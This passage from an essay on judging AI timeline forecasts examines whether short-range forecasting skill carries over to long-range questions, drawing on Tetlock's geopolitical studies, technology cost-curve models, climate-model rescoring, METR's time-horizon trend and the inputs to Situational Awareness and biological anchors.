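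Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) used a stricter definition, which required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. Alpöge's work with Claude might never meet that definition, while the Navier–Stokes result could meet it once a journal publishes it.

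### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Their forecasts were too low for Olympiad mathematics, the Millennium problems, hacking competitions and company revenue. But the AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI achieved, and more public worry about AI than there was. The direction of an error also depends on who made the forecast. In 2025 AI moved faster than the superforecasters had expected and slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, so a reader could use the same year to argue that forecasters are too cautious or too excitable.

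Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more *impressive* as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more *useful* only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The AI Digest's benchmark results fit the first half of this view fairly well. Revenue, which is one of the most direct measures of whether people find AI useful, doesn't fit the second half, because it exceeded the forecasts of a group that was probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else.

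The AI Digest survey's respondents forecast results on RE-Bench and FrontierMath very well but revenue and public concern poorly, so a single overall grade would mostly reflect the mix of questions. That is a problem for judging forecasts of transformative AI, which concern AI's effect on society, because most of the resolved questions are about test scores. Epoch AI suspects that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more. The survey's evidence on such effects so far consists mainly of two questions, on which respondents expected less than half the actual rise in revenue and about nine times the actual rise in public concern.

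## Does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range forecasts?

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413 people in the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, so a reader might want to give extra weight to her view of when transformative AI will arrive. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. The forecaster was accurate about AI over one to three years.
2. The skill or model behind those forecasts also drives her long-range forecast.

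If a forecaster's accuracy on short-range questions reflects skill, and that skill carries over to long-range questions, her long-range forecast deserves more trust than that of someone who did worse. Resolved questions can support the first premise, but they do little to support the second, because a timeline forecast also depends on judgements that no short-term question tests.

### Same short-term forecasts, different timelines

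Suppose METR's 50% time horizon stands at ten hours, and forecasters A, B and C all expect it to keep doubling every seven months. A thinks AI will be transformative once it can do tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours), which the trend reaches in about two and a half years. B thinks AI will need to do tasks that take ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, which adds four years. C thinks METR's tasks leave out so much of real work that no time horizon would show that AI is transformative, and gives a median date of 2060 for transformative AI. All three make the same forecast for next year's time horizon, so they will get the same score on it.

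In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. In the AI Digest's survey, people with short AI timelines and people with long ones forecast benchmark results about equally well.

Doubt about whether short-term skill carries over to long-range forecasts greatly weakens the evidence from a good record. Suppose A's short-term record puts the odds that A is a better forecaster than B at 20 to 1, or about 95%. If there is a 30% chance that this skill carries over to the long-range question, and otherwise A and B are equally likely to be closer to the truth, the chance that A's timeline is better is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 64%. That is odds of about 1.7 to 1. With a 90% chance of carrying over, the odds would be about 10 to 1. More short-term questions can't fix this, because even if A were certainly the better short-term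 forecaster, a 30% chance of carrying over would give A's timeline only a 65% chance of being better.

### Forecasts for the next 25 years

Very few long-range probability forecasts have been scored. The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues), which scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

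The samples were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 were specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to how often the change happened. This is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

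| Years ahead | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: others | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists did better than other forecasters on proliferation but not on borders. The proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

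Everyone's errors grew with the horizon, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Part of the growth has nothing to do with skill, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easy to score well on. Comparing each score with the score from simply forecasting the base rate removes most of this effect. At 25 years, the proliferation specialists' error was still only half the base-rate forecast's error. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at five and ten years, but only about 12% lower at 25.

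Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell more slowly for forecasters who did well early on. The proliferation specialists fit this pattern, since their score worsened by 0.03 between 5 and 25 years while the other forecasters' worsened by 0.05. But the pattern does not seem to hold across the two topics. At five years the border forecasters clearly beat the base rate and the proliferation specialists only matched it, yet the proliferation specialists did far better over 25 years, so someone choosing whom to trust in 2002 could easily have picked the wrong group. The five-year comparison is rough, because only one country on the proliferation list went nuclear within that time.

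These results have other limitations. Every case of proliferation comes from India, Pakistan or North Korea, and India and Pakistan tested their weapons in the same year. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. For unlikely events, they had to choose between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and concede that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Few people would call AI slow-moving, so it is a poor match for these subjects.

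The study also includes forecasts of nuclear war, which resemble AI timelines more closely because the event had not happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years and the others gave 13%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. But for the next hundred years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, which are too close for the specialists' better record to help anyone choose between them. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 to 0.73.

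### Why old forecasts teach so little

Governments, companies and think tanks have published thousands of long-range forecasts. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them, and describes seven obstacles.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 report forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that can beat anyone at chess would count. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check if nobody collected the right data, as with a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. There is seldom a baseline to show whether a forecast was difficult. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they often had little reason to try hard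 because nobody had a concrete plan to check the results. Few studies can show why some forecasts were more accurate than others. It is also unclear how well accuracy on one kind of forecast predicts accuracy on another.

Recent AI forecasts avoid some of these problems. The XPT and LEAP collected probabilities, set deadlines and decided in advance how to settle most questions. This will make the forecasts easier to score in 2050, but it doesn't show readers in 2026 how accurate they will be.

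Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate how quickly expert accuracy declines. The well-known claim that experts' accuracy falls toward chance after five years comes from Tetlock's earlier work. In that work, experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years, which is a small decline from a low starting point.

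To get more data, Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which checked forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could verify 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and analysed 423 after removing outliers. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late.

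About 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 37% of those for more than 20 years. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The success rate doesn't seem to fall as the horizon lengthens, but the allowed error grows in proportion to the horizon. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still succeed, so errors measured in years could triple between 10 and 30 years without lowering the success rate.

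Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method beat random guessing, but the test can't show this, because a method failed only if there was strong evidence that it was worse than guessing. Expert judgement succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, and still passed because the shortfall could have been luck. Extrapolating trends from data succeeded 49% of the time. This doesn't clearly favour trend-based AI timelines over surveys of experts, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, whose authors and period may explain the difference as well as the method does.

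Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. It treated every forecast as a prediction of *when* something would first happen, which produced some odd results. A 1978 report forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because employment had passed 55% in 1985. AI timelines are predictions of when something will first happen, so this particular problem wouldn't affect them.

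### Testing one method on many technologies

Researchers have had more success where they could apply one method to many similar cases. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six rules for predicting costs, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. The best were Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and a general form of Moore's law, in which they fall by a fixed percentage each year.

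Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. Two things can then go wrong. New shocks arrive every year, and their combined variance grows in proportion to *τ*. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, and this error repeats every year, so its variance grows with *τ*². Together they give:

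Expected squared error ∝ *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

With five years of data, the right-hand side is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year forecast. The typical error is the square root, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one. With 16 years of data, the ratio is about 6.5. A forecaster can therefore look good over a short period and still be badly wrong later. An error in the trend is hard to notice after one year, when random shocks account for most of the squared error. With five years of data, that trend error accounts for 80% of the squared error after 20 years.

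Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. They explained the excess by allowing each year's shock to carry over partly into the next. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the same forecast errors, so that part of the test is in-sample, though they fitted only one parameter. The result lets them attach probabilities to a forecast for a single technology. For example, they gave solar panels about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

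The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent, since many overlap and all come from the cost histories of 53 technologies. Almost three-quarters of the technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data stops around 1972 because it came from a book published that year. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 other technologies, including nuclear power, because their full histories showed no clear fall in costs. A forecaster at the time would not have had those full histories.

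*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law gave a forecast that was too high or too low, Wright's law usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so the success of both rules does not amount to two independent checks. The direction of the errors varies between studies. At horizons beyond 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which both experts and cost curves predicted slower improvement than occurred.

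### Rescoring climate models

Climate scientists have only one Earth to test their models on, but they can use physics to separate a model's errors about the climate from its errors about human behaviour. A climate model needs an assumption about future *forcing*, which is how much greenhouse gases and other influences change the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. The model then calculates the resulting warming. A good model can still predict the wrong temperature if people emit less than the modellers assumed.

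*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with observations. Ten were consistent with the observed warming over time. Fourteen were consistent when the paper compared warming per unit of forcing, which removes most of the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, whose middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. That scenario assumed forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. Wrong inputs therefore explain roughly half of the error that critics had blamed on the model.

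Rescoring can also show that a forecast succeeded partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the oceans would warm immediately, which made the modelled climate respond too strongly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled. One projection from 1970 had among the best scores for temperature but was inconsistent with observations once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the success of the most accurate early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". The average skill score across all the projections was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting the inputs did not raise scores overall.

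Cotra's biological anchors model can be corrected in a similar way, and using the measured growth rates as inputs moves its date to around 2030. Climate scientists could check their corrected projections against warming that had already happened, but nobody has yet observed how much computation transformative AI requires. That requirement is the most uncertain part of the model, and changing the other inputs doesn't test it.

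Rescoring may still be useful for AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that governments won't slow AI development. If governments do slow it, an evaluator could adjust the forecasts, provided the forecasters had published in advance how their dates depend on spending and computing power. Without such a rule, a forecaster could blame any miss on the slowdown.

### Should forecasters pool AI with other technologies?

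AI capability has neither a long record nor an agreed theory of how developers' inputs translate into effects on society. Forecasters could instead draw on the record of other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar panels.

Pooling data across technologies helps when each one has a short record. Many of Farmer and Lafond's technologies had only 15 or 20 years of data, and pooling them showed how far such technologies usually stray from their trends. AI has a shorter history, so its forecasts have more to gain from pooling. The method applies directly to some of AI's inputs, such as the price of computation, because the sample includes transistors, memory chips and hard disks. The measured errors already reflect the risk that a trend will break, since the sample includes technologies whose trends did break.

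Pooling would also make AI forecasts less certain. On METR's trend, the time horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, improved about 2.3-fold a year. In that sample, faster-improving technologies also had larger random shocks. If that relationship extends to METR's trend, then assuming six years of data, the time horizon should grow about 380-fold in five years, with roughly a two-thirds chance that growth falls between 23-fold and 6,200-fold. That range is equivalent to between 2.6 and 7.4 years of growth on the trend. This is only a rough illustration, because it treats task length as though it were a cost and goes beyond the range of the data, but it shows how uncertain a forecast from a short, fast trend can be.

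One argument against pooling is that some technologies have more consistent units of measurement than others. A watt of solar capacity means the same thing in 1980 and 2010. Farmer and Lafond had trouble even with television sets, which improved so much that price alone is a poor measure of their progress. AI benchmarks are harder to compare over time, because developers max them out and researchers replace or revise them. A forecaster who joins several benchmarks into one long trend has to decide how to convert points on one into points on another.

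People also disagree about which technologies resemble AI. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* notes that *MIT Technology Review*'s forecasts, which seem to have emphasised scientific breakthroughs, have a poor record, whereas electronic components improved rapidly for decades and transformed many industries. It is reasonable to expect a long, steady trend if AI is like the integrated circuit, but the relevant record is much less encouraging if AI still needs a breakthrough.

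Another objection is that AI may speed up its own development, whereas Farmer and Lafond's model assumes a constant average rate of improvement. Computing is a partial precedent. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which it improved at an increasing rate over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. If AI research accelerates as much as some forecasters expect, assuming a constant rate could become inaccurate much sooner, and we can't use data on chemicals from the 1960s to predict when.

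I think pooling makes sense for the cost of computation, and as a warning against narrow intervals for trends in capability.

It helps much less with the last step of a timeline forecast. Farmer and Lafond could calculate the chance that solar power would undercut a rival by a given year because they specified the rival's cost. A forecaster who extends an AI trend has no such number, so A, B and C could all accept the same pooled forecast of time horizons and still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

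## Can a trend model be tested on data it was not fitted to?

Farmer and Lafond could test one forecasting rule on 53 technologies. A forecaster who extends an AI trend has only one history, so the forecast can be tested only on data that arrive after publication. Some well-known timeline forecasts are now old enough for such data to exist. Cotra's biological anchors model dates from 2020. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, came out in June 2024, and METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025.

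### Rebuilding a forecast as of its publication date

A tester can use the later data through a *frozen reconstruction*, which has four steps:

1. Fix the date on which the forecast appeared.
2. Restore the data and modelling choices of that day, including any mistakes that later versions corrected.
3. Project forward, with an interval as well as a central figure.
4. Score both against what happened next.

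Saks calls this walk-forward validation. He argues that it supplies the held-out sample that forecasters never set aside.

Restoring the original data is difficult because old measurements change. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 and 5.4 minutes to about 3.5 minutes each. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A line fitted to the current figures for models from 2019 to early 2025 therefore relies on revisions that were not available in March 2025.

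For a central figure, the score can simply be the size of the error. An interval needs a rule that rewards it for being narrow and penalises it for missing:

Interval score = width + (2/*a*) × distance from the interval to the outcome

Here *a* is the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside the interval, split equally between the two sides. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. An 80% interval has *a* = 0.2, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds as much to the score as ten units of width.

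Even a careful reconstruction is weaker evidence than a prediction recorded in advance, because the person rebuilding the model knows how things turned out. Forecasters rarely document every choice, so the tester has to fill gaps and can do so in ways that make the model look better or worse. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian warned in 2005 that out-of-sample tests do not by themselves prevent data mining, since a tester can try several reconstructions and report only the best.

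### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives AI models and paid professionals the same set of tasks, now 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. For 29% of the tasks METR lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's figure. Each model usually attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

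ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

In this formula, *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. This ratio is close to the fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure.

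METR then plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. Because release dates enter the calculation only at this second stage, how well the curve fits a model's results on the tasks is no evidence of how well the line will predict later models.

### Testing the seven-month trend

In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. It also noted that progress since 2024 might be faster, with a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. The table projects time horizons forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using doubling times of seven and four months, and compares them with METR's later measurements.

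| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The seven-month trend was too low every time. Measurement noise could explain the first two errors, but the projection for February 2026 was well below METR's interval. Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon that month, about 15 months earlier than the trend implied. METR measured it on the revised tasks, but the revision raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon only from 50 to 60 minutes, far too little to explain the gap. The trend was still closer than a forecast that stayed at 50 minutes, missing Opus 4.6's horizon by 2.2 doublings rather than 3.8.

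The four-month doubling did much better, and both rates were available in March 2025, so a tester in 2026 could easily pick the faster one and report a success. A frozen reconstruction should use the seven-month rate, because that was METR's headline. Later accounts can misstate the headline rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which would make METR's trend look far more accurate than it was.

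On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted what it would be at the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend continued, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Five weeks later METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. By March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

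If the answer is 100 hours, her original interval will score badly (lower scores are better). Its score is its width, 1.4 doublings, plus a penalty for missing by 1.3 doublings. Because she left 40% of her probability outside the interval, the penalty is five points per doubling, which brings the total to about 8. A much wider interval of 10 to 160 hours would score 4. If the answer is 24 hours, her interval does better, scoring 1.4 while the wider one still scores 4.

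But METR's task set could not settle the question. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and nearly all of Cotra's interval lies above that. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 was imprecise, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours, about the same as the central estimate for the model before it. Cotra put more weight on Opus 4.6 having completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once.

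### Which years to fit

The choice of years to fit changes the projection as much as later events have. In January 2026, METR reported doubling times for several periods, on both its old and new tasks. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's revised 50% horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) at each rate.

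| Data used | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards, new tasks where available | 196 days | July 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 2023 onwards, old tasks | 165 days | February 2028 | October 2029 |
| 2023 onwards, new tasks | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 onwards, new tasks | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The dates for a working month differ by about a year and a half, and those for a working year by two and a half years. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add about 2.3 doublings, which would take 15 months at the slowest rate and seven at the fastest.

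The longest and shortest windows in the table are both reasonable choices. A long window contains more models, so a few unusual ones matter less. If the underlying rate has changed, a short window is better because data from 2019 would reflect the old rate. Choosing between them requires judging whether progress has permanently sped up.

Saks gives METR's change of tasks too much credit in treating it as the nearest thing in this literature to an out-of-sample check. The overall doubling time hardly moved, but METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so its long-run trend line on the new tasks still uses the old measurements for the earliest models. From 2023 onwards, where METR could compare the two versions directly, the new tasks made progress look about 20% faster.

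### When the pace changes

A line fitted to a long history changes little when the pace of growth has changed only recently. Suppose horizons double every seven months for six years and then every three and a half months for one year, with models spread evenly over the whole period. A straight line through all seven years gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, close to the original seven. Extending that trend from the latest model predicts about 3.5-fold growth over the next year. If the new pace continues, the actual growth will be nearly 11-fold.

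Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a doubled pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The measurements come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, so they are not time horizons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

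At 1.1, a forecaster could keep the old trend, but at 2.9, a year of progress would now take about four months. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of this uncertainty because it reflects only one way of doing the analysis.

The shape of the change also affects the forecast. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models and found that the data also fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump adds to the level once, while a steeper slope adds more every year, so the two versions diverge as the forecast gets longer, but they are hard to tell apart with only a year of data after the change.

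How far the trend can be extrapolated depends on what caused the acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the pace could keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation extends a trend in the *rate* of progress, which has clearly changed only once so far.

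Outsiders can't reconstruct METR's estimate in full because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but they can test what the estimate implies. If Anthropic's models keep improving at 1.9 times the old rate, the faster improvement should be visible in its public models during 2027.

### Whether the scale stays the same

All of these tests assume that a doubling means much the same thing anywhere on the scale and in every version of METR's tasks. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), examined the first assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going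 from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They tested their curve on tasks it had not been fitted to. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups, predicted success on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Its predictions scored better than the simpler curve's on all 12 of their measures. This is a proper out-of-sample test, and it shows that they can better predict how existing models do on unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't show that anyone can predict how next year's models will do, because the data was held back by task rather than by year.

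Nguyen and Fithian's results are consistent with METR's upward trend. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's line. The conversion to hours is weaker, and forecasters need it to say when AI will handle month-long projects. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest tasks now available, which take people about 30 hours.

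Cotra raises a related doubt about very long tasks. Debugging one program can be an hour of work that can't be split up, but a year-long software project may be many shorter tasks joined together. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and the line on METR's graph would understate what it could do. She thinks dividing projects up probably won't fully work, because doing it well can itself take months.

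The human timings are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carried that uncertainty through METR's calculations. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes little because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for any given horizon by more than eight months in either direction. The slope would be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

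For the seven models in Costa's audit that were measured on both the old and new versions of METR's tasks, each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). An eightfold rise on the old tasks, from one hour to eight, would be about twelvefold on the new ones. A forecast made on the old scale could therefore look too low even if AI improved exactly as predicted. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take about 31 models measured on both versions, and METR re-estimated 14.

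Testers can't easily switch to a trend based on training compute, because so few systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. No open-weight model in the sample had a time horizon, and no closed model released in 2026 had a compute estimate. A forecaster who fits a curve to the few systems with both is therefore using older closed models to represent all the others. Costa wants forecasters to account for the changes in measurement first, then publish a frozen backtest alongside any date they predict.

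METR has started to replace the old scale. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

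The gap looks even larger inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. It estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for the best models of September 2026, while the companies' figures for real research work come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing the same models on both measures narrows the gap, but the METR-style figures are still 33 and 41 times as high.

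These comparisons may exaggerate the difference. Naam's METR-style figures are extrapolations from another index, and some of the work that employees give to AI may be impossible. If a quarter of that work were impossible, no model could reach 80% success, and the 80% horizon would stay close to zero however good the models became. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the seven-month rate. Anyone who extends METR's line to forecast when AI will do real research has to decide how much of that gap is genuine.

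### The inputs to *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's forecast has more parts than METR's trend, so a tester can check some of them separately. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. As Saks reconstructs the argument, growth in physical computing power adds about half an order of magnitude a year, and more efficient algorithms add about the same. "Unhobbling", or removing limits on a model's usefulness, for instance by giving it tools, adds one or two more in total. Aschenbrenner estimated a total of about five orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2027. He compared this with the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that a second leap of that size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

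| Part of the forecast | Can testers check it yet? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms, about tenfold a year together | Yes | Roughly right |
| Rapid growth in investment | Yes | Faster than he projected |
| AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Yes | About $60 billion in March 2026, on the most generous estimate |
| Unhobbling, one or two orders of magnitude | No agreed measure | Unknown |
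| Five orders of magnitude are enough for an AI researcher | By the end of 2027 | Open |

Nathan Delisle audited the first part a year after publication and found the overall pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the line, which is six months of progress at Aschenbrenner's pace. Aschenbrenner's rate of tenfold a year is close to the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute that Scott Alexander used when he reassessed Cotra's model. Aschenbrenner took his rates from the years up to 2023 and applied them to later ones, so the match Delisle found is an out-of-sample success, though some of the estimates of algorithmic progress behind it are rough.

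The revenue estimate came three months before the deadline, when AI revenue was growing fast, so it probably overstates the miss. A public scorecard written two years after the essay rated three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. The best of them were three to six months behind the leading proprietary models. That was a serious mistake about geopolitics, but it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, so counting it alongside the growth of computing power would make the overall grade less useful as a test of the predicted AGI date.

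The date depends on the last two rows of the table. At one order of magnitude a year, crediting unhobbling with two orders of magnitude instead of one makes the date a year earlier, and no measurement can currently show which is right. If building an AI researcher takes seven orders of magnitude instead of five, the date is two years later, even if every input was exactly as Aschenbrenner predicted. He based the figure of five on one comparison between earlier models, and the later data on chips and algorithms don't test it.

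What happens by the end of 2027 will provide some evidence on that step. METR's finding of a faster pace at Anthropic is some evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, but the useless evaluations are some evidence against it, because a researcher has to be able to decide what is worth measuring. Even an AI that could replace an AI researcher would not necessarily be transformative. That would also depend on how quickly companies, governments and laboratories put it to use, which effective compute does not measure.

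### The inputs to biological anchors

Cotra's model is easier to examine in parts because it separates how much compute developers can afford from how much transformative AI requires. The main error Alexander found in the affordability part was in algorithmic efficiency. Measured effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her model, a difference that compounds to a factor of nearly 700 over six years.

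Components are worth checking because the absence of transformative AI so far is almost no evidence about the model, while an error in one of its inputs became obvious within a few years. A frozen reconstruction must keep that error. The version with corrected growth rates is a new forecast, and so is Cotra's 2022 update, which raised the hardware estimate about tenfold, gave more weight to the anchors with lower requirements, and changed the definition of the target. Saks objects that no rule set in advance governed those changes. Each version should therefore have its own record, starting from its publication date.

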